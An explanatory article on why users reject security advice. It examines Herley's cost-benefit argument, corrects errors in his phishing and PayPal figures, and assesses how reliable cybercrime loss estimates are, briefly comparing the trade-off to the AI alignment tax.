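# Why users reject security advice, and what security measures cost them

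## What does it mean to reject security advice rationally?

Security advice is any instruction, rule or warning that tells people what to do to avoid an attack, such as choosing a strong password, reading a web address before logging in, or turning back when the browser shows a warning. Many people ignore it, and security specialists have often seen this as the user's failing. Since 2009, some researchers have argued that ignoring the advice is often sensible because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents. The phrase "rational rejection" comes from the subtitle of *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research.

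The median person had 80 online accounts in 2018, up from 25 in 2006, according to earlier studies cited by Charnsethikul, Fattepurkar and colleagues (2026) in *Replication*. Banks, employers and shops all give their users much the same password rules, and Herley lists the common ones. A password should be long, mix letters with digits and special characters, and not be a word in any dictionary. Users should not write it down, share it or use it on a second site, and they should change it often. Someone with 80 accounts who followed all seven rules would have to invent and memorise 80 nearly meaningless passwords, then replace them regularly.

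Few people come close to having a unique password for every account. Charnsethikul and colleagues surveyed 437 students, staff and faculty at the University of Southern California in September and October 2025. For the median respondent, only 40% of passwords were unique. While 94% used a password manager, a program that stores passwords and can also generate them, only 26% regularly used it to generate passwords. The burden of managing passwords may have eased a little since 2024. NordPass (2026), which sells a password manager, puts the average at 120 passwords per person, down from 168 two years earlier. But according to Compare the Cloud's *Password counts fall for the first time in six years* (2026), the company polled 1,509 of its own users, who may well have more accounts than most people.

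### What the advice protects against

Whether the effort is worth making depends on the attack. In phishing, the attacker sends a message that leads the victim to a fake login page, where she types her password. In keylogging, malicious software on her computer records every key she presses. Neither attack involves guessing, so a long, unusual password protects her no better than a short one. Herley points out that the rules against weak passwords, writing passwords down and sharing them do nothing against either attack, and that frequent changes and unique passwords help only marginally.

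Password strength matters when the attacker has to guess. In online guessing, he tries passwords on the site's login page. The site can lock the account after a few failures, so a six-digit PIN can be enough. In offline guessing, he has already stolen the site's file of scrambled (hashed) passwords and tests guesses on his own machines as fast as they will run. A password has to be far stronger to resist this, but the site could remove the risk by protecting the file properly. Herley complains in a later essay, *More is Not the Answer*, that users are doing work that engineers could do once for everybody.

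A man-in-the-middle attacker intercepts the connection between a user and a website, and can read or alter what passes between them. For instance, a tampered router can send someone trying to visit her bank's site to a copy of it. Certificates, the digital documents browsers use to verify a website's identity, are meant to prevent this. The browser shows a warning if a certificate has expired or has the wrong name.

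### Lazy users, hard tools or a bad bargain

Herley distinguishes three explanations for why people ignore security advice: they are lazy, the tools are too hard to use, or following the advice takes more effort than the benefit is worth.

The traditional explanation for why users reject security advice is laziness. Shostack + Friends' blog post *Industry to Customers* (2005) cites a typical example, a survey of 319 incidents that attributed roughly 40% of computer security problems to "recklessness and apathy". The British telecoms company BT started from a similar view in the 1990s. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Are Humans the Weakest Link in the Security Chain?*, a group there asked the researcher Angela Sasse to find out "why these stupid users can't remember their passwords". BT's accountants had pushed for the study because the cost of resetting forgotten passwords kept rising.

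*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) drew on 139 questionnaires and interviews with 30 people at two companies, one in technology and one in construction. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. One employee said he had no choice because the system made him change his password every month. Others kept the same word and changed the number at the end (name1, name2, name3). Many also understood the threat poorly, including one who thought a stranger was very unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name.

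The strongest evidence against the laziness explanation is that users behaved well when they saw a reason to. At the construction company, where physical and computer security were weak and the dangers were obvious, staff took exemplary care of their own passwords. Adams and Sasse concluded that the careless behaviour came from overload and ignorance of the threat, both of which the organisation could fix. Their evidence is mostly self-reports from a small sample, so it identifies causes but not how common each one is. The older view persisted after their study. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was still urging practitioners to stop calling users the weakest link. *Still treating users as the enemy*, from Bentham's Gaze, finds the same attitude in companies that send their staff fake phishing emails and then tell those who open them that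 they have failed a test.

The case for blaming the tools also dates from 1999. Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email whose interface was good by the standards of the day. Twelve experienced email users had 90 minutes to send a secret message to the five members of a fictional campaign team. Four succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Seven encrypted it with their own public key instead of the recipients' keys, so the recipients couldn't read it, and most of the seven never recovered from the mistake.

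These participants spent an hour and a half trying, so they were not lazy. But the experimenters had set them the task, so we can't tell from the test how many would have bothered at home. Whitten and Tygar were aware of this, and observed that security is usually a secondary goal (people sit down to send email, not to manage keys) and that users may give up on it altogether if it is too difficult or annoying.

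A whole field grew out of these two papers. Sasse's *Designing for the Human Element in Security* lists its conferences and books, including the annual Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, which began in the mid-2000s. But email encryption hardly improved. In a later test of a newer program, Mailvelope, only one of ten pairs of participants managed to write to each other securely, according to SC Magazine's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study*.

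Herley accepts much of this, but objects that a better interface or a clearer lesson still leaves the user with a task that nobody had shown was worth doing. Security specialists had no data on whether people who follow the advice fare better than people who ignore it, yet they kept adding more. The US government's computer emergency team listed 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text. Herley disagrees with Adams and Sasse on one point. They wanted organisations to teach their staff more about the threats, but he thinks the specialists need the teaching, because they talk about the worst that could happen while users go by what usually happens.

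The explanations overlap, because difficult measures take more effort, but they lead to different remedies. An employer who thinks users are lazy will train and discipline them. A designer who thinks the measures are too difficult will redesign the interface. Herley would drop the rules whose benefits no longer justify the effort of following them, and rank the rest.

The University of Southern California offers a small test case because it gives everyone there a free commercial password manager. Charnsethikul and colleagues found that 35% of respondents knew about the offer and 15% used it. Poor publicity explains only part of this, since just 24% said they were interested after the survey told them about the offer. The researchers identify the effort of switching and worries about long-term access as the main barriers. Almost everyone already had a password manager of some kind, so another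 one probably offered little benefit, and a judgment that switching wasn't worth the effort explains the low uptake better than laziness does.

None of the three covers people who could not follow the advice even if they wanted to. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, describes users who do not control the device, account or registered identity they would need to comply.

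### What "rational" means

Rejecting a piece of advice is rational, in the sense that matters here, when the expected benefit to the person deciding is smaller than the cost to that person. Suppose an attack does harm H to each victim, and following the advice for a year lowers someone's chance of becoming a victim by Δp. The expected benefit is Δp × H. If following the advice costs her C in time and trouble over the same year, rejection is rational when

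C > Δp × H.

Suppose a piece of advice lowers a user's yearly chance of losing $200 from 2% to 1%. Following it saves her $2 a year on average. If it takes her an hour a year, she is better off ignoring it.

H includes only the harm that falls on her. If her bank refunds stolen money, she mostly loses the time she spends sorting the matter out. Herley calls such indirect costs, along with the effort of following advice, "externalities". Economists more often use that word for costs that one person's choice imposes on others who had no say in it. Her calculation leaves out these costs, even though an attacker can use her hijacked account to attack her friends or her employer. Refusing the advice may therefore be rational for her and still leave people worse off overall.

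Herley argues that the benefit of security advice is real but too small to justify the effort of following it. He says that strong and unique passwords are better than weak and shared ones, and he closes by noting that nobody should read the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies.

He also calls the weighing "implicit", meaning that users don't consciously calculate the risks. Someone who has clicked through dozens of warnings without coming to harm has learned something about the odds, even if she can't put a number on them.

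Under the definition above, whether a refusal is rational depends on the real odds and the real harm, which users may misjudge. In *More is Not the Answer*, Herley writes that users act on the costs and benefits they perceive, and that it hardly matters if they perceive them wrongly, because nobody can force them. That may well explain why they refuse, but it does not make the refusal rational. Charnsethikul and colleagues cite several studies in which people underestimated how easily attackers crack weak passwords and how dangerous it is to reuse them. If those studies are right, some refusals are mistakes. Researchers often repeat only the weaker claim that people act on perceived costs. *Echoes in the Digital Abyss* (2026), for example, cites earlier findings that people reject advice when they *feel* that its costs outweigh the harm. Millions of people might ignore a rule because it is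 bad or because they misjudge it, and researchers can only tell which by separately measuring the effort and the losses.

Herley concedes that the costs and benefits of following security advice are hard to calculate for an individual, so he calculates them for the whole online population of the United States. The resulting average may not apply to a particular user. As he notes in the later essay, one customer may have millions at an investment site where another has a few hundred dollars. Advice that wastes most people's time can still be well worth following for the few with a great deal to lose.

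### Advice and mandates

The person with 80 accounts cannot ignore every security rule, because some are enforced. A website can refuse a short password or a dictionary word at sign-up, and it can demand a new password every few months. But it cannot check whether she has written the password down or told it to a colleague, and it normally cannot see what passwords she uses elsewhere. Rules that a site or employer enforces are mandates. The rest are advice in the narrow sense, which she can ignore.

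A user who rejects a mandatory rule can only evade it, usually by following its wording while defeating its purpose. The employees who changed their passwords from "name1" to "name2" did exactly what the system demanded. Herley mentions password meters that rate "Pa$$w0rd" as very strong. Making a rule compulsory also changes the user's calculation, because she now compares the trouble of obeying it with the trouble of evading it, including any consequences of being caught.

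Herley argues that companies leave some good advice optional because they often cannot say precisely what they want users to do. Nobody has a definition of a "suspicious link" that a computer could enforce. A browser that shows a certificate warning cannot detect whether there is an attack behind it, so it leaves the decision to the user. When an organisation instead requires something it can define, such as password expiry, users may comply without gaining much security. Herley expects overwhelmed users to do the minimum on whatever is compulsory and to skip the rest.

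Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem with the alignment tax, which is the performance, money, time or convenience given up to make an AI system safer. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike warned that customers who notice a loss of performance will move to a less careful competitor. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose rivals launched with fewer restrictions and found wider use, though he added that the products also differed in other ways. People may treat this tax as they have treated password rules, by refusing it where they can and evading it otherwise.

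## How is the cost of advice compared with its benefit, and does the sum hold?

Herley compares the time everyone would spend following a piece of advice with the harm an attack does to its few victims. When advice takes time every day to prevent a rare attack, the cost is so much larger than the benefit that none of the errors in his paper changes the result. His figures are less reliable for advice that takes a few minutes a year, and they can't be used to estimate the value of the precautions people already take.

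### Two limits on what advice may cost

Advice is worth following only if its yearly cost to the user, C, is less than Δp × H, the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Herley complains that security specialists commonly apply a weaker test, which counts any advice as good if it might lower the risk. Almost every tip passes that test, however long it takes to follow.

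Let p be the victimisation rate, the share of users who suffer the attack in a year. Advice cannot prevent more attacks than occur, so Δp is at most p and the benefit is at most p × H, the average user's expected loss. If C is greater than p × H, following the advice costs users more than the attack does, even if the advice works perfectly. This limit is cruder but easier to apply, because it requires knowing only how common the attack is and how much harm it does.

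Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes longer than this to follow each day takes up more of users' time than the attack does, and advice that prevents only half of the attacks has to take less than half a second a day. The magazine Communications of the ACM called the one-second limit "frighteningly low". It is so low because every user spends time on the advice every day, while only one in a hundred loses ten hours a year to the attack.

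### Who bears the costs

Herley divides the costs of online banking fraud into direct ones, meaning stolen money, and indirect ones:

| | Direct cost | Indirect cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | None (they gain the money) | They don't care |
| Banks | Stolen money | Damage to their reputation |
| Users who become victims | Possibly some stolen money | Effort of sorting it out |
| Other users | None | Effort of learning and following advice |

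The direct costs cancel out, since the attackers gain exactly what the banks and victims lose. The indirect costs benefit nobody and can be far larger. In Herley's example, a spam campaign sent 350 million messages and brought in $2,731 of sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, the recipients lost 1,944 hours. At $14.50 an hour, that is about $28,000, ten times the spammer's sales.

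The time that spam wastes is an externality in the economic sense, because the recipients had no say in it. The effort of following security advice fits less well, because users decide whether to make the effort and get any benefit themselves. It is an externality only from the point of view of the criminal, or of a security specialist who asks for users' time without paying for it.

The harm that an attacker does to other people through her account is a textbook externality, but Herley's table has no place for it.

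### A minute a day against phishing

The paper's best-known calculation concerns the advice to read a web address carefully before logging in, so as to recognise a fake site. Herley supposes that this takes each user a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year. He puts the share of users who fall for phishing at 0.37% a year and supposes that each of them loses ten hours. The expected loss is then

0.0037 × 600 minutes = 2.22 minutes a year.

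Even if reading addresses put an end to phishing, users would be spending 365 minutes to save 2.22, or 164 times as much.

He values an hour of a user's time at $14.50, twice the US minimum wage, so one hour from each of the 180 million adults online in the United States is worth $2.6 billion. Advice that takes each of them a minute a day would cost $15.9 billion a year. The time victims spend clearing up after phishing is worth $96 million, and stolen money adds about $60 million, or 33 cents per user. Together, these losses are roughly a hundredth of the cost of the advice.

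Only the victimisation rate and the amount of money stolen come from earlier research. For the rate, *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) relied on two studies. In the first, Herley and Florêncio observed 436,000 users of a browser toolbar for three weeks and found that 101 typed a previously used password into a known phishing site, which works out at 0.4% a year. In the second, Moore and Clayton estimated the number of victims from visitor statistics on the phishing sites and arrived at 0.34%. The figure of 0.37% is halfway between the two.

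The ten hours lost per victim and the minute a day spent following the advice are assumptions, but the ten hours would have to be far too low for the advice to save users time overall. If 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year, the advice breaks even only when each victim would lose more than 1,600 hours, about 41 weeks of full-time work. If each victim loses ten hours, 61% of all users would have to fall for phishing every year for it to break even.

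The minute a day is easier to dispute. Someone who logs in to her bank once a week and looks at the address for two seconds each time spends 1.7 minutes a year on it. That is less than the 2.22 minutes a year she can expect to lose to phishing, so the habit would be worth the time if it removed at least four-fifths of her risk. But she first has to know what to look for. Herley describes how phishers moved from bare numeric addresses to misspelled names, and then to addresses with the bank's real name in the wrong place, while some real banks use addresses that don't contain their name at all. An hour spent learning all this would equal her expected loss from phishing over 27 years.

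### Errors in the figures

Herley concludes that advice that halves the risk of phishing should take no more than 0.36 seconds a day, but this is the limit for advice that removes the risk altogether. Halving the risk saves half as much, so the correct limit is 0.18 seconds a day, which makes his case stronger.

Herley also overstates the benefit of the advice by assuming that everybody who types a password into a phishing site loses ten hours. A year earlier, he and Florêncio had estimated that only half of these people have their accounts compromised, because some change the password in time, some banks stop the transfer, and some phishing sites go down before the phisher collects anything. If only that half lose ten hours, the expected loss falls to 1.1 minutes, and following the advice takes 329 times as much time as users lose to the attack.

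The estimate of stolen money is probably too low. Herley and Florêncio multiplied the number of compromised accounts by $200, the median loss in a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner. The correct multiplier for a total is the mean, which was $886. They rejected it because a few people with enormous claims can inflate it, and they warned that their own estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Using the mean gives a total of $270 million, or $1.50 per user. At $14.50 an hour, that would justify about six minutes a year, still far fewer than 365.

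A larger error is in Herley's estimate of how much all password advice together could save, which he bases on PayPal, the online payment company. PayPal's security chief, Michael Barrett, put total fraud at 41 basis points, or 0.41%, in an interview for Computer Weekly's *PayPal security measures help stamp out fraud*. Herley quotes this figure but uses 0.49% of PayPal's revenue without explaining the change. He gets $8.8 million, or 13 cents for each of 70 million active users. At the minimum wage, that pays for about one minute of each user's time a year.

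Barrett almost certainly meant 0.41% of the money passing through PayPal, a sum far larger than its revenue. eBay owned PayPal at the time, and eBay's annual report for 2008 (*Form 10-K*) defines PayPal's loss rate as a percentage of payment volume. The rate was 0.35% in 2006 and 0.29% in 2007. STVP's *Coping with Fraud* (2024), a talk about PayPal's early years, also measures fraud against total volume.

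According to eBay, its payments business handled $60.1 billion in 2008 and had $2.4 billion in revenue. At a loss rate of 0.41%, fraud on that volume would be $247 million, 28 times Herley's figure. That is $3.52 per active user, or 29 minutes at the minimum wage. At the lower loss rate for 2007, it would be 21 minutes. Messmer's interview, *PayPal CISO outlines antifraud strategy*, gives a volume of $37 billion for an earlier year, and even that would mean $152 million of fraud at the 0.41% rate.

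A user could choose a few good passwords in half an hour a year, but not in one minute. However, PayPal's total includes every kind of fraud, and better passwords would not prevent some of it, such as sellers never sending the goods. Barrett also said that phishing was not among the top five threats that could cause PayPal losses, according to Dark Reading's *PayPal CSO* (2007). If those five all counted as fraud, phishing made up at most a sixth of the total, which would justify at most five minutes per user a year. None of these figures includes the time that victims lose.

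The result also depends on the wage used to value users' time. Herley uses the minimum wage for PayPal and twice that for the national totals. At the higher wage, the 29 minutes fall to 15. The PayPal figures therefore justify spending anywhere from a few minutes to half an hour a year on following advice. That range is too wide to show whether a modest password rule is worth following, but it does show that a rule taking a minute a day is not.

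### Precautions that already work

Losses may be low today partly because many people are careful. When Schneier recommended Herley's paper in his blog post *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009), a reader named RH objected that phishing would become more lucrative and more common if nobody taught users about it.

Suppose 5% of users would fall for phishing each year if nobody took any precautions, and existing precautions reduce this to 0.37%. If each victim loses ten hours, those precautions save the average user 28 minutes a year. But p × H, calculated from the present rate, is only 2.22 minutes. This is the most that further precautions could save, and it doesn't measure the value of the precautions people already take.

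Herley and Florêncio's economic model lends RH some support. They compare phishers to fishermen who share a fishing ground. New phishers join until phishers earn, on average, no more than they would from other work. If users became easier to fool, average earnings would rise at first and attract more phishers. Once average earnings had fallen back to their earlier level, there would be more phishers, stealing more in total.

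Herley can reply that he is mainly concerned with new demands on users. If people otherwise behave as they do now, p × H is the right limit for an additional rule. He also concedes that "much, or even most" of the existing advice is beneficial, so he does not have to claim that people's precautions achieve nothing. Low losses also cannot be due to advice that hardly anyone follows, and he points out that the vast majority of users ignore the rules on password strength and reuse without apparent harm.

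The reply does not cover Herley's proposal to retire old advice. Anyone who wants to drop a rule needs to know how many more people would become victims without it, and current losses don't show that. Herley admits that nobody knows how many accounts attackers break into because of weak, reused or written-down passwords. *More is Not the Answer* puts the burden of proof on those who ask for users' time. That is a fair way to decide about new rules while the data are missing, but it can't establish that an old rule is useless.

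### What a few seconds are worth

A user who skips her daily minute of reading web addresses does not earn 24 cents. Few people can sell a spare minute, let alone a spare second, so multiplying the total of 180 million people's scattered seconds by an hourly wage may be misleading.

This objection does not affect the comparison between 365 minutes and 2.22 minutes, which does not depend on a wage. The comparison assumes that a minute is equally unpleasant whether it is spent on a daily routine or in the middle of ten hours of dealing with a bank. Most people would probably mind a minute with the bank more, but the advice would be justified only if they minded it 164 times as much.

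Herley argues more generally in *More is Not the Answer* that users have no unclaimed effort for security to draw on. Websites depend on advertising and compete for every second of users' attention, and investors valued Facebook at $100 billion because they expected it to turn that attention into earnings. Small demands also add up. If two billion people each spend five seconds a day typing passwords, the daily total is 1,389 years of full-time work. Herley therefore wants security advice to be effort-neutral, so that anyone who asks users for more time must also say where users can save the same amount.

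This argument is based on competition for people's attention, without any measurement of how much effort they have left. Attention is clearly valuable to advertisers, but its value to them is not a measure of what users lose by giving some of it to security. Someone who looks at a web address for two seconds instead of an advertisement may lose nothing. The amount of effort people will make is also not fixed. In Adams and Sasse's study, the construction company's staff took exemplary care of their passwords because they could see the danger.

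The argument is more convincing about the total time that advice takes. If each of the 51 tips on the US government's list took two seconds a day, a user who followed them all would spend more than ten hours on them every year. That is as much time as a victim loses in the example with the 1% attack. Any adviser can say that his own tip is harmless, and may be right, even if all the tips together take this long.

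### Average harm and ruinous harm

Security specialists tend to describe the harm to a victim, H, but the average harm per user is p × H, where p is the probability of becoming a victim. Herley observes that the worst case is therefore 1/p times as bad as the average, or 270 times as bad for phishing. Someone who hears about the worst case and then sees nothing happen year after year will stop listening. In his later essay, Herley asks why, if the worst case is typical, everyone isn't hacked every day.

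The probability of a breach is easy to leave out of the sum. Another reader of Schneier's blog, Ati, imagined a small business with 1,000 online customers who each spend half an hour a year on security. At $15 an hour, that time costs $7,500 a year, while a breach might cost the business $20,000 or destroy it. Ati took this to show that the sum can look different for a single firm. But if the damage is $20,000, the precautions pay for themselves only if they lower the yearly chance of a breach by at least 37.5 percentage points. A reader called Peter objected that the customers spend the time while the business gets the benefit.

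Ati's point about collapse is harder to dismiss. People insure their homes against fire even though the premium is higher than their expected loss, because they could not afford to replace the house. Similarly, a user may be right to spend more than Δp × H to avoid a loss that would ruin her. Under Herley's formula, a 1% chance of losing $100,000 is no worse than a certain loss of $1,000, but few people would agree.

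For bank fraud, Herley's best reply is that customers already have something like insurance. Under a US rule called Regulation E, a customer who reports an unauthorised electronic transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. Herley adds that large banks such as Wells Fargo promised to refund such losses in full, so the customer mostly loses time.

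The reply fails when nobody refunds the loss. The rule covers unauthorised transfers, so someone tricked into sending the money herself may not get it back, and no bank can restore deleted family photographs. The benefit also depends on how much a person has to lose. At Herley's wage, a minute a day costs $88 a year. With a 0.37% chance of being phished, a habit that removed the risk would be worth $88 a year to someone who stood to lose about $24,000 without a refund.

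### Who pays for the refunds

If the bank refunds all stolen money, being careful doesn't save a customer any money. But banks may cover the refunds by charging higher fees or paying less interest, in which case customers as a group still bear part of the loss.

Herley allows for this in his phishing calculation. He first counts the benefit of avoiding a refunded loss as zero, then supposes that users bear the whole loss, which gives the 33 cents each. Passing on the refunds cannot cost them more than the thieves took. But a customer who avoids a phishing site saves her bank the refund and gets back hardly any of that saving, so advice could be worthwhile for all the customers together and still be a waste of time for each of them.

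Banks also pass on indirect costs, which can be larger. If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers had needed an employee's help to reset a password, at $10 each, the bank would have spent $48 million, far more than its share of the $60 million lost to phishing across the country. But attacks are only one cause of resets. According to Communications of the ACM, strict password rules can easily cost a company more in resets than additional attacks would. Counting the cost of resets would make some security rules look worse.

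The loss of trust is a more serious omission. Herley and Florêncio thought phishing did more damage by making people distrust email and online shopping than by stealing their money. Herley includes reputation in his table of costs but never puts a figure on it. Reading addresses for a minute a day would be worthwhile only if the lost trust cost more than $15 billion a year and reading addresses prevented that loss. A much smaller loss could justify advice that takes a few minutes a year.

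### Protection that takes almost no time

Protection that requires almost no effort can meet even the one-second limit. Communications of the ACM gives the example of browsers that check each site against a list of known threats and interrupt the user only when she reaches one, so she spends no time on it otherwise. Some browsers also highlight the part of the address that identifies the site, so that users who want to check it can do so faster. The magazine's other example is a meter that rates new passwords but accepts almost anything. It also takes almost no effort, but it may not achieve anything if it gives "Pa$$w0rd" a high rating.

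Another way to save time is to teach only the people who need it. Herley recommends this and mentions PhishGuru, which sends people a fake phishing message and teaches those who fall for it. A similar programme replaces phishing sites with a page of advice, so only people who follow a phisher's link see it.

If all phishing victims belonged to one-tenth of the population, that group's yearly risk would be 3.7%, and their expected loss, at ten hours per victim, would be 22 minutes. A ten-minute lesson that halved their risk for a year would save each of them 11 minutes on average, so it would barely be worth their time. Giving the same lesson to everybody would take nine times as much time as it saved.

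## How large are cybercrime losses, and how reliable are the estimates?

Advice against an attack can save each user, on average, no more than the total losses from the attack divided by the number of users. If an estimate of the losses is ten times too high, advice can look worthwhile even when it costs users several times what it saves. If the estimate is too low, users may reject advice that would have saved them more than it cost. Most estimates come from surveys, which are much less accurate for losses than for opinions.

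### How one answer becomes $10 billion

In a survey of cybercrime losses, most people have nothing to report and a few have lost a great deal. Those few answers therefore affect the estimate far more than the others, unlike in an election poll, where every answer carries the same weight. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) describes the errors that result.

A survey of a representative sample of people can still measure losses very poorly, because a few victims can account for most of the total. In the 2007 Gartner survey that Herley used to calculate phishing losses, the median loss was $200 but the mean was $857 (his earlier paper has $886). At that ratio, the worst-hit 1% of victims would account for about 59% of the money. Gartner had surveyed about 4,000 people a year earlier, and about 128 of them said they had fallen for phishing, so the worst-hit 1% was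 roughly one person. Javelin, another firm, surveyed the same number of people and found only about three phishing victims.

Errors in the answers don't cancel out either. Someone who lost $500 can understate her loss by at most $500, but she can overstate it by any amount. Florêncio and Herley compare this with surveys of sexual behaviour, in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the averages must be equal. The gap almost disappears among the 90% of respondents who report fewer than 20 partners, so most of it comes from a few men who report very large numbers. Cybercrime researchers have no second group whose answers would reveal the exaggeration.

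The survey firm then scales the answers up to the whole country. If 1,000 respondents represent 200 million people, every dollar that a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the total. A single unverified claim of $50,000 adds

$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion.

In a survey of 1,000 people, one respondent's claim of $7,500 in phishing losses adds $1.5 billion to the national estimate. That is 25 times what Herley estimated phishers stole in the United States in a year.

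The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, nearly made an error of this size in 2006. It surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft and threw out two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it contradicted the record. Those two answers would have added $37.3 billion to the agency's estimate of $15.6 billion. Its estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, each more than three times the 2006 estimate.

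The number of victims can be wrong too. If victims are five times as likely as other people to answer a survey, the survey will count about five times too many. Florêncio and Herley suspect that this happened in Gartner's survey, which found a victimisation rate ten times the one researchers found without surveys. False answers also inflate the count when an attack is rare. If an attack hits 1% of people and another 1% habitually make things up, half of the reported victims may be made up.

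Herley's case against security advice is stronger if losses are low, but he and Florêncio are not the only ones who distrust the surveys. They cite Ryan and Jefferson, who reviewed fourteen cybercrime surveys and found no reliable data on which to base decisions.

Surveys can also underestimate losses, and Florêncio and Herley's example of household wealth shows why. The richest 0.01% of American households hold about 11% of the wealth, but a sample of 1,000 households has only a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. If everyone answered honestly, most small surveys of cybercrime would similarly miss the largest losses. The Federal Reserve deals with this by sampling rich households separately, but nobody has a list of people who are likely to have lost large sums to phishing.

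### The trillion-dollar figure

Florêncio and Herley found claims from a two-year period that put cybercrime losses anywhere from $560 million to $1 trillion. The larger number matches an estimate of worldwide losses published in 2009 by the antivirus company McAfee. Slides from the University of Cambridge (2012) describe McAfee's method as "very dubious multiplication".

The number soon reached politicians. *Sizing Cybercrime* (Cobb, 2015) notes that President Obama quoted McAfee's figure. In March 2009, AT&T's chief security officer, Edward Amoroso, gave the same number in written testimony to a US Senate committee, but he presented it as the criminals' revenue, which is different from the cost to everyone else.

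The method behind a similar British figure is easier to follow. In a February 2011 report for the Cabinet Office, the defence contractor Detica estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of its national income. Companies bore £21 billion of this, mostly through stolen business secrets and espionage. According to the Cambridge slides, Detica estimated the stolen secrets as a percentage of turnover. Doubling the assumed percentage would therefore double the estimated loss from these thefts, regardless of how much was actually stolen.

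Experts and the press widely disbelieved Detica's report, and the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence asked for a better estimate. In the resulting study, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012) warn that exaggeration can also lead to bad policy. Inflated counts of phishing sites and attackers had persuaded some police forces that the problem was too large and scattered to tackle, even though a few gangs were behind many of the incidents. Anderson and colleagues thought pursuing those gangs could achieve far more than telling the public to install antivirus software and anti-phishing toolbars.

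Firms still made larger claims later. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* mentions one that put the cost of cybercrime at about $1 trillion in 2019 and another that expected $6 trillion a year by 2021.

### What criminals take and what defence costs

Anderson and colleagues collected the best available figure for each type of crime, often an estimate of what the criminals earned. For example, researchers placed a series of orders with illegal online pharmacies, whose order numbers went up by one with each sale. By comparing the numbers on two of their own orders, the researchers could work out how many other customers had bought something in between. Where Anderson and colleagues had a figure only for Britain or only for the world, they usually estimated the other from Britain's 5% share of the world economy.

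They add up three kinds of cost to society. Direct losses are what victims suffer, including the time they spend sorting things out, which Herley counts as indirect. Indirect losses arise because the crime exists at all, as when people are afraid to bank online. Defence costs cover everything from antivirus software to policing, and in principle the inconvenience of taking precautions. The balance between these costs differs greatly from one type of crime to another:

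| Type of crime | Example | Yearly loss per citizen | Defence and indirect costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old crimes now committed online | Tax and welfare fraud | A few hundred dollars | Defence costs far less than the loss |
| Crimes that the internet has changed | Payment card fraud | Tens of dollars | Defence costs about as much as the loss, and indirect costs are several times higher |
| New crimes | Fake antivirus software | About two dollars for all of them together | At least ten times the loss |

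A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion keeping spam out.

The tenfold ratio of defence and clean-up costs to losses for new crimes depends heavily on two rough estimates. One is that users worldwide spend $10 billion a year cleaning up infected computers. This comes from a consumer survey whose reliability Anderson and colleagues call "highly questionable", though they lowered the result to be cautious. The other is that companies spend $10 billion on general defences, a figure the researchers trust only to an order of magnitude. They print no totals because they feared people would quote them without the caveats, but their items add up to roughly $2.5 billion in losses from the new crimes and $26 billion in defence and clean-up costs. Without the two rough estimates,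 the ratio would be a little over two.

Anderson and colleagues say that a government should keep spending on defence against cybercrime as long as each extra pound prevents at least a pound of losses. Comparing total spending with total losses can't show whether the last pound did so, which means that high defence costs don't prove the money is wasted. Their advice to spend less on antivirus software and more on catching criminals is plausible, especially where one gang causes much of the harm, but their totals don't establish it.

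The study also estimates the cost of lost trust, which Herley left out. According to a European survey, security fears kept 16% of people in Britain from banking online, and each new online customer saves a bank about $70 a year in support costs. Anderson and colleagues put the loss at $700 million a year for Britain and $10 billion for the world, but stress how uncertain these figures are. Even if reading web addresses restored all of that trust worldwide, the gain would be smaller than the $15.9 billion that spending a minute a day on it would cost Americans alone.

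Everything counted in the study, including worldwide tax and welfare fraud and all the defence spending, adds up to about $225 billion, less than a quarter of McAfee's $1 trillion figure. The total excludes losses from stolen business secrets. Clayton, who co-wrote the study, said in the talk *Plus Ça Change* (2019) that there was still no compelling evidence of how much companies lose this way.

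Most of the group repeated the study seven years later. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) found much the same pattern, although smartphones had replaced PCs and many services had moved to the cloud. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. About half of all property crime was now online, as the group had guessed in 2012.

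That last finding is based on victim surveys from several countries. Surveys are better for counting victims than for estimating losses, because each respondent can add only one victim to the count. The loss estimates still vary widely. Clayton mentions an Australian survey that suggested losses of hundreds of dollars per person a year, and a European project covering six countries that found ten euros.

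### Losses that people report

Adding up losses from complaints avoids the problem of scaling up from a survey sample. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public can report online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion (IC3, 2026). A false claim of $50,000 adds $50,000 to that total, but it could add $10 billion to an estimate scaled up from a survey.

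Ten years earlier, IC3 had received 288,000 complaints, with losses of about $1 billion, according to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals. Over the decade, complaints rose 3.5-fold and the average loss rose sixfold, to $20,699. More reporting could explain the rise in complaints, but it would not by itself make each loss larger.

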